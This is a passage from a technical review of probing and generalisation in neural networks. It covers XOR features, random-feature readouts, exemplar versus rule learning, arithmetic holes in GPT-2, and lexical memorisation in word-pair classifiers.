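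$$m = \frac{\alpha^2 - \beta^2}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}.$$

If the direction for $a$ is twice as strong, $m$ is 0.6 and the probe classifies every clean test item correctly. In Llama-2-13B, the simple features do vary much more than their XOR.

It is less clear why individual features should be stronger than their XORs. Training may give more of the model's capacity to features that it uses often. Or the XOR may be a side effect of interference. If the model computes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present, a probe can pick up that small difference. Both accounts suggest that XORs of three or more features should be weaker still. I think the argument does describe a type of spurious correlation, in which $a$ and the XOR happen to coincide in the probe's training data. But this type is harder to control for than the familiar ones, because a researcher can list topics and wordings to balance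 but can't list every combination of everything the model encodes.

Strong simple features don't remove all of the danger. If $k$ unrelated features are all constant in training and all reversed in the test, and each has its own XOR with $a$, the margin becomes $(\alpha^2 - k\beta^2)/(\alpha^2 + k\beta^2)$. With $\alpha$ twice $\beta$, four such features reduce it to zero. This would fit the common experience that probes get gradually worse as the test data moves away from the training data. The remedy from the toy case applies here too. Adding some chemistry to the training set means the XOR no longer coincides with truth.

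The formula for $m$ is also the formula for the memorisation leak, written in different notation. If $a$ and $b$ are equally strong, their salience is $S(1;2) = (\alpha^2 - \beta^2)/(2\alpha^2)$, and substituting this into Lippl and Stachenfeld's $S(1;2)/(1 - S(1;2))$ gives the same expression. When a representation of two yes-or-no features encodes the pair as well as each feature, it encodes the pair as an XOR direction.

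### Accuracy from random features

The discussion so far has assumed that the representation contains the property. But a linear probe might succeed on almost any sufficiently rich representation, whether or not the network learned anything relevant. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove a version of this. With enough random features, a linear readout can recover any sufficiently smooth property to any accuracy short of perfect.

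The exact statement has three main assumptions. The inputs come from a fixed distribution on a bounded space (a compact one, in the mathematical sense). The features are independent random functions of the input, with values no larger than $K$, whose products average out to some continuous kernel. And each of the $k$ quantities to recover has a norm of at most $R$ in the space of functions that belongs to this kernel, where a small norm means, roughly, that the quantity varies smoothly by the kernel's own standard of similarity. Then

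$$d \geq \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon \, \delta}$$

features are enough for a linear readout with mean squared error at most $\epsilon$ to exist, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The proof writes each quantity as an average over all possible random features and replaces that average with a sample of $d$ of them, so the error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$.

How much this threatens a given probing result depends mostly on $R$. For a single quantity with $K = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 2,000 features if $R = 1$ and 200,000 if $R = 10$. Fewer may be enough, since the bound is only a guarantee. The position of a large object in a picture is plausibly a smooth function of the pixels, but the truth of a sentence surely isn't a smooth function of its letters, and random features would probably do badly on it at realistic widths.

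The theorem also covers only one input distribution. It shows that a good readout exists for inputs of the same kind, but not whether a probe trained on one dataset will work on another. Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where probes had to recover two hidden numbers. They trained the probes on points near the centre of the range and tested them on points further out. With 1,024 features, probes on a network trained to report the numbers reached an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 1.00 on the outer points, compared with 0.89 for probes on a network with random weights.

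To tell the cases apart, they ask how much of the representation the property takes up. Their strictest standard, a "linear world model", requires most of the variance in the activations to be a linear function of the chosen properties. Reverse predictivity tests for this by running the regression backwards, from the properties $z$ to the activations $f$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\| f - W_{\text{rev}} z - \mu \|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\| f - \mathbb{E} f \|^2}.$$

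If activations have one coordinate for the property and 999 unrelated coordinates that vary just as much, a probe can read the property perfectly, but the reverse $R^2$ is 0.001. The similarity form suggests that a low reverse $R^2$ should matter for new items, because when a property contributes little to the similarity between activation vectors, other features that coincide with it in training can easily outweigh it, as pattern and shape did in the toy case.

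Kutluozen and colleagues add two more diagnostics. One is spectral concentration, which measures whether the leading principal components of the activations are linear functions of the properties. The other is transfer to new conditions. High scores on all three diagnostics are necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model. A network that encodes a property faithfully, but along a curve, will score low.

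They applied the diagnostics to image encoders, among them DINOv3-B/16, using computer-drawn scenes with twelve known object positions. Linear probes on the pretrained encoder had an average $R^2$ of 0.88. Probes on the same architecture with random weights scored 0.33, or 0.66 in a later analysis that tuned the penalty on the probe's weights, so part of the apparent gap came from the probe's settings. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the pretrained encoder and 0.02 for the random one. The pretrained encoder had clearly learned something about position, but most of its variance was unrelated to position. Within the DINOv3 family, larger encoders gave better probes and a lower reverse $R^2$.

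When the drawing style changed, DINOv3-B/16 still did better with pretrained weights than with random ones, by a fairly wide margin. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 with pretrained weights and from 0.51 to 0.23 with random ones. But the encoder CLIP-B/16 did about equally well across styles with pretrained weights (0.34) and random ones (0.31), and the older ResNet-50 did better with random weights (0.46) than with pretrained ones (0.27).

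The most difficult result for compositional claims comes from 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple rendered scenes. Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on every value of two factors but only half of their pairings. On the held-out pairings, the pretrained DINOv3-B/16 reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 and the untrained version 0.96. The high score on new combinations therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between "the network learned these factors" and "it learned nothing". A linear probe on the raw pixels also does almost perfectly on ordinary held-out images from this dataset, so the task is easy even without a network. On two other datasets, the pretrained encoder did much better than the untrained one on held-out pairings.

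An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control for the representation, just as random labels are a useful control for the probe. The authors expect their diagnostics to apply unchanged to language models, but all of these measurements come from vision experiments.

### Linearly encoded but not linearly readable

Probes can also fail on new items because of superposition, where the model packs many concepts into few dimensions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that even if a model encodes every concept linearly, by adding a fixed vector for each active concept, there may be no linear probe that can recover the concepts.

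Let concept 1 have the vector (0.5, 0.5), concept 2 the vector (1, 0) and concept 3 the vector (0, 1), with one concept active at a time. A linear probe for concept 1 trained only on concepts 1 and 2 can separate them perfectly. But concept 3 lies on the same side of the boundary as concept 1 and further from it, so the probe classifies concept 3 as concept 1, with more confidence than it has for concept 1 itself. More varied training data would not fix this, because the vector for concept 1 is exactly halfway between the other two and no straight boundary can separate it from both. A nonlinear classifier could still distinguish all three.

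Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate how many dimensions are needed to recover the active concepts from a model's representation. With a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, nonlinear methods that exploit this sparsity need about 920 dimensions, and linear methods need about 20,000. A typical language model layer has around 4,096. The estimates come from asymptotic formulas and invented concept counts, so they are a rough guide at best. In simulations where the researchers knew the true concept vectors, a nonlinear method that used those vectors recovered the active concepts almost perfectly, including in combinations absent from training. But the method had to solve a new optimisation problem for each input, and nobody knows the true vectors in advance for a real model. When the researchers had to learn the vectors from data, their methods failed as the number of concepts grew.

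## Experiments with learners whose training items are all known

The similarity equations in the previous section predict how a probe will treat a new item if we know every training item and how alike the items are. Researchers rarely know that much about a language model's training, but when they choose a learner's whole training set themselves, they can add or remove particular items and see how the answers to new ones change. Psychologists ran such experiments on people long before anyone ran them on language models.

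### Rules and resemblance in people

In a typical artificial-grammar experiment, people study strings such as MTVRX, which follow hidden rules about letter order, and then judge which new strings follow the same rules. The psychologist Arthur Reber began this work in the 1960s and concluded that people abstract the rules without noticing. But new grammatical strings tend to look like the studied ones, so people could also judge them correctly by similarity.

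Vokey and Brooks (1992), in *Salience of Item Knowledge in Learning Artificial Grammars*, tested people on grammatical and ungrammatical strings. Within each group, some strings differed from a studied string by a single letter and others by at least two. People accepted grammatical strings more often than ungrammatical ones. They also accepted near copies of studied strings more often than distant strings, even when the near copy broke the rules. Vokey and Brooks concluded that both the grammar and memory for particular strings affect these judgments.

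Perruchet (1994) objected that memory for fragments of two or three letters explains both effects. Suppose MTVRX is a studied string. A test string that changes only the last letter keeps three of its four letter pairs, so it looks familiar. An ungrammatical string tends to share fewer pairs with the studied strings, so it looks less familiar. On this account, people neither retrieve a whole string nor know the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, had already tested this explanation with ungrammatical strings made entirely of legal pairs in illegal places. People were very poor at judging these, though still better than chance. In another experiment, people's ability to recognise letter pairs was enough to account for their scores on a standard grammaticality test.

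Defenders of abstract rules could cite two findings, but both also fit the use of specific studied strings. Knowlton and Squire (1996) report that people with amnesia classify new strings normally, so the judgments can't depend on conscious memory of what they studied. Knowlton and Squire grant, however, that the patients could be using either specific strings or rules unconsciously. The second finding is that people can classify strings written in a new set of letters, only slightly less well. Changing the letters removes every familiar letter pair but keeps the pattern of repetition. For example, MTTVX and BDDFK both double their second letter, so someone could recognise the new string by analogy with a single old one.

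In *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule*, Allen and Brooks (1991) told people a rule, so there was no doubt that they had one. An imaginary animal was a "builder" if it had at least two of three features, such as spots, long legs and an angular body, and a "digger" otherwise. After practising on a few animals, people classified new ones more slowly and made more errors when the new animal closely resembled a practice animal from the other category. Resemblance affected answers on these conflict items even among people who could state the correct rule. At least in people, rule use and resemblance seem to be matters of degree, so experiments should measure how much each contributes.

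### One test item, three training sets

Dasgupta and colleagues designed such a measure for machine learning. They keep the test item fixed and change the training set. In their illustration, the test item is always a green circle. Green objects are called "dax" and purple objects "fep", so colour determines the label and shape is a distractor.

In the cue-conflict condition, the training items are a green diamond (dax) and a purple circle (fep). Colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the learner's answer for the green circle shows only which feature it picks up more readily. Dasgupta and colleagues measure this feature-level bias as accuracy minus 50%.

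The zero-shot condition replaces the purple circle with a purple diamond, so no training item is a circle and shape no longer predicts the label. A learner that uses the colour rule answers "dax" for the green circle. A learner that goes by overall resemblance gives the same answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the green diamond and nothing with the purple diamond.

The partial-exposure condition keeps both diamonds and adds the purple circle, again labelled "fep". This does not affect a rule learner, because colour still explains every label and shape does not. A learner that compares whole items now has some evidence for labelling the green circle "fep", because the purple circle has the same shape.

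| Condition | Training items | Features shared with closest "dax" | Features shared with closest "fep" | Colour rule | Overall resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | 1 | 1 | not determined by the data | tie |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | 1 | 0 | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond and purple circle (fep) | 1 | 1 | dax | tie |

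The exemplar-versus-rule score is the difference in accuracy on the test combination:

$$\text{EvR} = A_{\text{zero shot}} - A_{\text{partial exposure}}.$$

A pure rule learner scores 0, and a higher score means more reliance on overall resemblance. The subtraction matters because both kinds of learner can succeed in the zero-shot condition, and many out-of-distribution tests of probes have this form. When researchers train a truth probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about chemistry, chemistry is a feature value that the training set never contained, like the circle. The partial-exposure version would add only false chemistry statements to the training set and then test the probe on true ones.

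### Linear models, Gaussian processes and networks

Dasgupta and colleagues first ran the protocol on points in a plane, with one cluster of points for each combination of features. A linear classifier scored zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training points, scored high, and a network with two hidden units scored between the two.

The similarity form of a fitted model explains the first two results. Suppose the target is +1 for "dax" and −1 for "fep", and colour and shape are one-hot coded. In both the zero-shot and the partial-exposure condition, minimum-norm fitting then gives green a weight of +1, purple a weight of −1, and shape no weight. The green circle therefore scores +1 in both conditions, so the difference between them is zero.

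Now suppose that identical items have similarity 1, items that share one feature have similarity $k$, and items that share none have $k^2$. The usual Gaussian-process kernel has this form. In the zero-shot condition, the two training items get coefficients $a$ and $-a$, where $a - ka = 1$, so the green circle scores

$$ka - k^2 a = k.$$

Solving the three equations for partial exposure gives a score of $k^2$. The answer is still "dax", but the extra training item cuts the margin from $k$ to $k^2$.

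How much this matters depends on the length scale, the distance over which the Gaussian process treats points as similar. The cluster centres were 6 units apart along each feature, and fitting the kernel gave a length scale of 5.2. If we treat each cluster as a single point, $k = e^{-36/(2 \times 5.2^2)} \approx 0.51$, so the margin falls from 0.51 to 0.26. With a length scale of 8, it falls only from 0.75 to 0.57. Since the points scatter around their centres, a smaller margin means more errors. This agrees with Dasgupta and colleagues' measurements, in which the score fell as the length scale increased.

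A linear model can also show the effect if its input encodes combinations of features. When the researchers added the product of the two features as an extra input, the linear model's score became clearly positive. A penalty on squared weights reduced the score, and a penalty on absolute weights, which tends to set unneeded weights to exactly zero, reduced it to zero. The result resembles the memorisation leak from the previous section, and a linear probe on a language model's activations may show the same effect.

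The tests on real data gave larger effects. For film reviews, the label was positive or negative sentiment and the distractor was whether the review contained the word "film". A small recurrent network trained on no reviews containing "film" classified such reviews with 84% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 30.1% in the partial-exposure condition, where half of the training reviews of the opposite sentiment contained the word but no training reviews of the tested sentiment did.

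A network that was indifferent between two neighbours would score about 50%, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation. The network's 19.7% accuracy in the cue-conflict condition shows that it also found "film" easier to learn than sentiment. The score of 0.54 therefore reflects both exemplar use and a preference for the easier feature. Dasgupta and colleagues also compared many pairs of features in photographs of celebrities. The average score stayed positive even where neither feature was easier to learn. In one case, networks had to classify people as male or not, with hair colour as the distractor. They identified 75% of blond men correctly when the training set contained no blond people, and 60% when blond women were added.

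Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the score measures more than sensitivity to a spurious correlation. The distractor and the label have a correlation of 0.58 in the partial-exposure condition, and other training sets with the same correlation led to much higher accuracy. But those sets included examples of the combination being tested. In the comparison with photographs, such examples made up a quarter of one class, so the higher accuracy is hardly surprising. The comparison does show that a correlation coefficient alone isn't enough to predict what a learner will do with a new combination.

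### Learning in the weights and learning from the prompt

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can learn from training, which changes their weights, and from examples in the prompt, which change their answers but not their weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on both kinds of learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

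Each item had two features, A or B and X or W. AX and AW shared one label, BW had another, and the test item was BX. A learner that uses only the first feature gives BX the label of BW, while one that compares whole items splits its answers evenly between the labels of AX and BW. The researchers included a third label so that this even split could be distinguished from random guessing among all three.

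Small transformers followed the rule completely when they learned the labels in their weights, but split evenly between AX and BW when they had to take the labels from examples in the prompt. Before the prompt test, the researchers had trained these transformers on tasks where either strategy would work, so this training had not favoured either.

A 70-billion-parameter language model fell in between. The researchers gave it colour words and shape words as features and nonsense words as labels. In a control condition where neither feature was more predictive, the model relied on colour more than shape. When one feature predicted the labels, the model followed that feature more often than in the control. A 7-billion-parameter model did so less, and a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner.

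Chan and colleagues suspect that rule-like patterns in language encourage this behaviour, and that only larger models learn them. As evidence, they report that a small transformer trained on sequences that required the rule then applied the rule to new sequences in the prompt. Making the small transformers bigger without changing the data did not have this effect.

The finding that learning from weights was fully rule-based seems to conflict with the result from the film-review network, which also learned in its weights. The two studies used different architectures and very different stimuli, with Chan and colleagues' two features occupying separate halves of the input vector, so it would be unwise to draw a general law about neural networks from either. The findings still matter for probing, because if a researcher records activations after a prompt that contains worked examples, the model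 may already have compared the new item with those examples, and the probe may be reading the result of that comparison.

### Removing the neighbours

The most direct test for routing is to remove the familiar items. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this with arithmetic in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on sums $a + b$ with both numbers from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 possible problems. When trained on a random 70% of them, the model answered the rest with 100% accuracy.

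A random split is a weak test here because almost every test problem has a close neighbour in the training set. Most problems have eight neighbours in which each number differs by at most one. The chance that all eight fall outside the training set is $0.3^8$, or about 0.007%, so we should expect fewer than one of the 3,000 test problems to have no such neighbour in the training set.

The researchers then held out a square block of problems instead, with both numbers between 40 and 60. This removed only 441 problems, so the training set was larger than before. The model answered problems near the edge of the square correctly but failed on those in the middle, leaving a hole in the map of its accuracy. Similar holes appeared in other places on the grid, with larger grids, and in three related tasks, including modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The larger models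 Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also had holes. GPT-2's hole disappeared when the square was only 10 wide.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on nearby cases. The models' success at the edge of the square supports this conclusion. The disappearance of the hole in the small square is weaker evidence, because the two squares differ in more than how far their problems are from the training examples. If both squares are centred on 50, the large one removes every problem in which both numbers are in the forties, so no training example adds 4 and 4 in the tens column. The small square leaves some of these problems in the training data. A model that had learned column addition from examples of each step could therefore also fail on the large square and succeed on the small one.

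In the next experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write out the addition digit by digit before answering. Its errors now formed triangles instead of a hole in the middle. The model could solve sums such as 42 + 43, where every step had appeared in training. It could not solve 47 + 48, which requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column, a step absent from the training set. This is a limited form of recombination, since the model assembled new sums from steps it had memorised. Whether we call such a model rule-based depends on how small the memorised parts have to be. Hu and colleagues require a finite set of parts that a reasonable training set can easily cover. The table of digit additions seems to meet that requirement, although they classify the model as case-based.

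Earlier studies found that small networks trained on modular addition can learn a general algorithm long after memorising their training examples, a phenomenon called grokking. Hu and colleagues repeated one such experiment with some of the examples removed. Test accuracy still rose late in training but stayed well below training accuracy, so the algorithm seems to depend on which examples are available.

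Changing the prompt and training could also reduce the failures. When the researchers put a program for addition in the prompt and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to quote and carry out each line, 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits were enough for over 95% accuracy on twelve-digit sums. GPT-3.5 already had some skill at addition from pretraining, so this accuracy did not come from the 100 examples alone.

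In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) applied related tests in a world small enough to list in full. Each of its 256 possible scenes has one object on the left and one on the right, each with a colour and a shape. Tiny transformers learned to answer three kinds of question about the scenes but never trained on the fourth, such as the shape of the object on the right. They ended at or below chance on that question, although their input always determined the answer.

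In some of these networks, a probe could still read the correct answer from the activations while the output depended more on the wrong object. So a probe can be right about new combinations when the model is wrong. Ootani also points out that the test is limited because looking up memorised answers was sufficient for the training questions, so the training data didn't determine how the network should treat the missing one. A failure on such a question therefore reveals the learner's bias, not a mistake about something the training data settled.

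### New words in familiar sentences

The arithmetic tests rearrange familiar numbers, whereas Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, kept the sentence structure familiar and changed the words. Their networks classified the logical relation between two sentences in an artificial language. For example, "all pigs sleep" and "some pigs don't sleep" are negations of each other, because exactly one of them must be true. The training sentences combined many nouns and verbs with a small, fixed set of words such as "all", "some" and "not".

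On new combinations of familiar words, four types of network scored between 93% and 96%. The researchers then introduced invented (nonce) words. A reader can tell that "all blickets wug" and "some blickets don't wug" are negations of each other without knowing what "blicket" or "wug" means. On pairs like this, with the same noun and verb in both sentences, the four networks scored 24%, 56%, 73% and 91%. Accuracy also varied widely between sets of invented words, although the sets had identical logical structure. With about nine times as much training data, the range narrowed to 74–86%.

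A second test took sentence pairs with invented words that a network had classified correctly, and swapped the two sentences in each pair. Negation is symmetric, so the correct answer should stay the same. After the smaller amount of training, the networks got only 57–67% of the swapped negation pairs right. This test controls for the possibility that the network couldn't process the new words, since it had classified the same words correctly in the original order. Accuracy was above 90% for some other relations, so the networks had learned a good deal about the structure, but their 95% accuracy on familiar words did not reveal how uneven that knowledge was.

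*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) also used invented words. Cacioli studied a generalisation that young children make. Children learn that balls are round, and they also learn that things with the same name usually have the same shape. Psychologists call the second an overhypothesis, meaning a generalisation about generalisations. Cacioli trained small transformers on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each of 32 nouns had a fixed shape word, while its colour and texture words varied.

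The transformers always preferred a trained noun's own shape word to a different one. For new nouns they were right 50–52% of the time, which Cacioli takes as evidence that they had not formed the overhypothesis. But this test can't support that conclusion. The transformers had no information about which shape went with a new noun, and both answer options were shape words, so even a learner that had learned that shape defines categories would have to guess.

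In a fairer follow-up test, Cacioli put one example in the prompt, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then asked about zulls. The correct shape word's average rank among the candidates improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example had thus made its shape word more likely in general, without tying it to "zull".

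Even this result can be explained without the overhypothesis. Training had never adjusted the vectors for the new nouns, and the transformers' activations for all of them were nearly identical (cosine similarity of about 0.999). When Cacioli substituted the vectors of trained nouns, the similarity dropped to its normal level. If a network can't distinguish the new nouns, it can't associate a shape with only one of them, whatever it has learned about shapes.

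Better evidence of shallow learning comes from a version where texture instead of shape defined some of the categories. The transformers chose the right texture word 98–100% of the time when the usual sentence frame was present, but only 14–24% with the noun alone, so they were apparently relying on the frame. A linear probe could identify the shape that belonged to each trained noun with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 11.5% when the labels were shuffled. Cacioli trained and tested this probe only on trained nouns, so its accuracy reflects associations the transformers had already stored.

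### Memorisers that resemble abstract learners

The studies described so far examine answers to new items, but another approach is to track the order in which knowledge appears during training. Jian and Manning (2026) found that GPT-2 began to distinguish classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within a class. They concluded that abstraction comes first. In a simple baseline that counted which words occurred with each verb, the two distinctions appeared in the opposite order.

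Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied with simulated learners that can't abstract at all. Each learner keeps separate counts for each of 71 verbs and never shares information between them. After $n$ observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of word $t$ as

$$\hat{P}(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 words, and $k$ controls the smoothing. Suppose a word has turned up 5 times in 100 observations. With $k = 0.01$ its estimated probability is 4.6%, close to the raw 5%. With $k = 1$ it is only 0.5%, because the learner starts out as if it had already observed every word once.

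| Smoothing $k$ | Class differences appear first | Differences within classes appear first | Tie, or not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

Changing one number reversed the apparent order, even though every learner in the table is a pure memoriser. This happened because Jian and Manning used different criteria for the two events. They counted classes as distinct once a verb was reliably closer to its own class than to the other, however small the distances were. They counted verbs within a class as distinct only once their average distance passed a fixed threshold. Heavy smoothing shrinks all distances, which delays the separation of verbs within a class much more than the separation of classes. GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, but the order of these two events can't establish that.

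In one setting of the simulation, each verb has 50 preferred words, 25 of which are shared by its whole class and no other. A probe trained on the counts for some of the verbs would very likely classify the rest correctly, because verbs of the same class have similar counts. High accuracy on held-out verbs would then come from a learner with no representation of the class beyond those similarities. Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that for distributed representations, where many numbers jointly encode each word, the difference between knowledge of individual words and knowledge of their class may not be well defined. Part of what makes "give" distinctive is what it has in common with "sell". If they are right, the question of whether a representation is "really" abstract may have no answer, and researchers should ask instead what it allows a model to do with new items.

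Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, make a related point about networks that do succeed on new combinations. Their networks received a picture of a coloured shape on a grid and had to produce the picture that would result from a given movement. Two shapes, two colours and two movements make eight combinations, and the networks trained on four. Of the other four, three differed from some training combination in only one respect, and the last differed from every training combination in at least two.

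When the task was to shift the shape across the grid, a specially designed network produced 100% of the pictures correctly for all the new combinations. An ordinary transformer produced about 40% correctly for the nearer combinations and none for the furthest. The special network's final layer copies pixels from the input and was built to favour copying whole rows and columns. The researchers could see where each pixel came from, and they found that the network was moving rows and columns. No part of the copying pattern corresponded to the object as a unit. When they trained the same design to rotate shapes, for which rows and columns are the wrong parts, it failed on new combinations.

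Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that near-perfect accuracy on new combinations can occur without compositional features. That seems right if the features have to describe objects. One could reply that moving rows and columns can shift any picture, so the network did not need to use shape or colour. On that reading, it did generalise from the right parts for its task, but the designers had supplied those parts. Either way, the researchers could infer little from the accuracy on shifting about what the network would do with rotation, and they found out why only by looking at the copying layer.

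### From controlled learners to pretrained models

When the training set is known, researchers can find and remove a test item's nearest neighbours, retrain the model and measure the difference. This gives causal evidence about what the answer depended on. Doing the same with a large language model would require repeating its pretraining without the selected text. For this reason, Chan and colleagues did not test learning from weights in their pretrained models. Even the arithmetic experiments controlled only the fine-tuning data, since GPT-2 and the other models had already been pretrained on a great deal of text that may have included sums.

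A probe can usually be refitted quickly on a changed training set, so the partial-exposure condition and the removal of neighbours can be applied to probes almost unchanged, with distance measured between activation vectors. If accuracy falls sharply when the nearest training items are removed, the probe was relying on them. Routing in the probe is less likely if accuracy stays high, though routing in the language model remains possible.

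The specific numbers are much harder to apply to other models. Most of these learners were small, and several were not trained on ordinary language. Since Chan and colleagues found more rule-based behaviour in larger models, GPT-2's failure on some arithmetic problems is poor evidence about a much larger model. The experimenters also built the stimuli from a short list of features. In natural text, nobody can list every way two sentences are alike, and an invented word may contain pieces that a pretrained model has often processed.

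## Word-pair classifiers that learned single words instead of relations

Word pairs are easier to control than natural sentences because researchers have only two words to choose. The clearest early case of a good score being explained wrongly comes from word-pair classifiers. These classifiers used word vectors that predate today's language models, but later studies of probes adopted the same tests.

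The task was to decide whether one word entails another, as "cat" entails "animal". The best-known case is hypernymy, where the second word names a category that includes the first, so "animal" is a hypernym of "cat" and "cat" is a hyponym of "animal". Each word has one fixed vector, built from the words that often occur near it in a large body of text. A classifier takes the first word's vector $x$ and the second word's vector $y$, and learns from labelled pairs to predict whether the first word entails the second. Several groups had reported that such classifiers beat methods that use no labels.

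Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, doubted that the classifiers had learned a relation. They built nine sets of word vectors from Wikipedia and gave the classifiers either both vectors concatenated, the difference $y - x$, only $x$ or only $y$. They used five existing datasets (Kotlerman, BLESS, Baroni, Turney and Levy). They scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts).

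### Recognising the word "animal"

Category words recur in these datasets. If "animal" is the second word of many true pairs, a classifier can learn to answer "yes" whenever it appears, which Levy and colleagues call lexical memorisation. They split each dataset at random and trained classifiers on only a one-hot code for the second word, which carries no information about the first word or about what either word means. On BLESS, the largest dataset, these classifiers reached an F1 of 0.960, and adding the word vectors didn't change that figure. On the other four datasets, the vectors raised F1 by between 0.07 and 0.16.

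The second test was a lexical split, in which no word occurs in both training and test pairs. Levy and colleagues divided the vocabulary into training words and test words and discarded every pair that mixed the two, about half of each dataset. The best F1 on BLESS fell to 0.665. On the other four datasets it fell by only 0.03 to 0.05, even though their training sets had also shrunk. Those four results alone might have suggested that the classifiers had learned the relation, since they did nearly as well on words absent from training.

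For the third test, Levy and colleagues kept the lexical split and compared the best classifier on each dataset with the best one that received only $y$. They also included a method that accepts a pair if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is above a threshold, and uses the labels only to set that threshold.

| Dataset | Best classifier | Second word only | Cosine similarity | Always "yes" |
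|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 | 0.168 |
| Baroni | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.667 |
| Turney | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| Levy | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

Removing the first word lowered F1 by less than 0.05 on every dataset except Baroni. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the F1 of accepting every pair. It is calculated from the share of true pairs in each full dataset, which the lexical split may have changed somewhat. If these values are roughly right, no method beat accepting every pair on Kotlerman or Turney, so those two rows support only weak conclusions. The BLESS and Levy rows are more informative because the classifiers did much better than that baseline and needed almost nothing but the second word.

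The Baroni dataset differs because its false pairs were made by shuffling the true ones. The same category words therefore occur in both true and false pairs, and a classifier that sees only the second word does no better than one that always answers "yes".

### Banana and animal

A classifier that has never seen a word in training can still recognise what kind of word it is. Levy and colleagues proposed that their classifiers had learned to spot "prototypical hypernyms", words that look like typical category names. The features with the largest weights fit this idea. They included "any", "every" or "other" just before the word, "kinds" two words before it, and "such" just after it, as in "animals such as cats".

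The fourth test checks the idea directly by recombining true test pairs. For example, (cat, animal) and (banana, fruit) become (cat, fruit) and (banana, animal). Both new pairs have a typical member in the first slot and a typical category in the second, but the relation doesn't hold. A classifier that detects the relation should reject them, while one that recognises typical words should accept them about as often as it accepts true pairs.

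Levy and colleagues did this for every dataset and classifier and plotted the share of mismatched pairs accepted, which they call match error, against recall. The points lay close to the line

$$\text{match error} = 0.935 \times \text{recall}.$$

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would thus also accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. Recombining pairs occasionally produces a true one, as when (banana, food) and (apple, fruit) give (banana, fruit). Accepting that pair would count as an error if it wasn't already in the test set. This inflates the match error, but it seems unlikely to explain a slope so close to 1.

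The mismatched pairs are conflict items because each word resembles those that fill the same slot in true training pairs. The lexical split had removed the memorised words, but the new words still shared a cue with the old ones, namely being typical category words. Most false pairs in BLESS don't conflict with this cue. They combine a noun with one of its parts, another member of its category or a random noun, so a classifier can reject most of them just by noticing that the second word isn't a typical category word.

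### The missing comparison

The algebra explains why the simplest of these classifiers had to fail. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of similarities to training pairs, like that of the linear probes discussed earlier. When the input is the two vectors end to end, the similarity between a test pair $(x, y)$ and a training pair $(x_s, y_s)$ is

$$K = x \cdot x_s + y \cdot y_s.$$

This compares first words with first words and second words with second words. With the difference $y - x$ as input, it becomes

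$$K = x \cdot x_s + y \cdot y_s - x \cdot y_s - y \cdot x_s.$$

Neither formula contains $x \cdot y$, the term that would compare the two words of the test pair. Washio and Kato make the same point more simply in *Undersampling Improves Hypernymy Prototypicality Learning*, where they write the score on concatenated vectors as $\theta_1 \cdot x + \theta_2 \cdot y$, one number for the first word plus one for the second.

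It follows that, with or without an offset,

$$f(\text{cat, animal}) + f(\text{banana, fruit}) = f(\text{cat, fruit}) + f(\text{banana, animal}).$$

If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive, so at least one of the mismatched pairs must also get a positive score. Lippl and Stachenfeld's argument about transitive equivalence has the same form. If each word belongs to only one true pair, a linear classifier that accepts all the true pairs must accept at least half of the mismatched ones. The measured slope is nearly twice this minimum, so the classifiers accepted considerably more mismatched pairs than the algebra requires.

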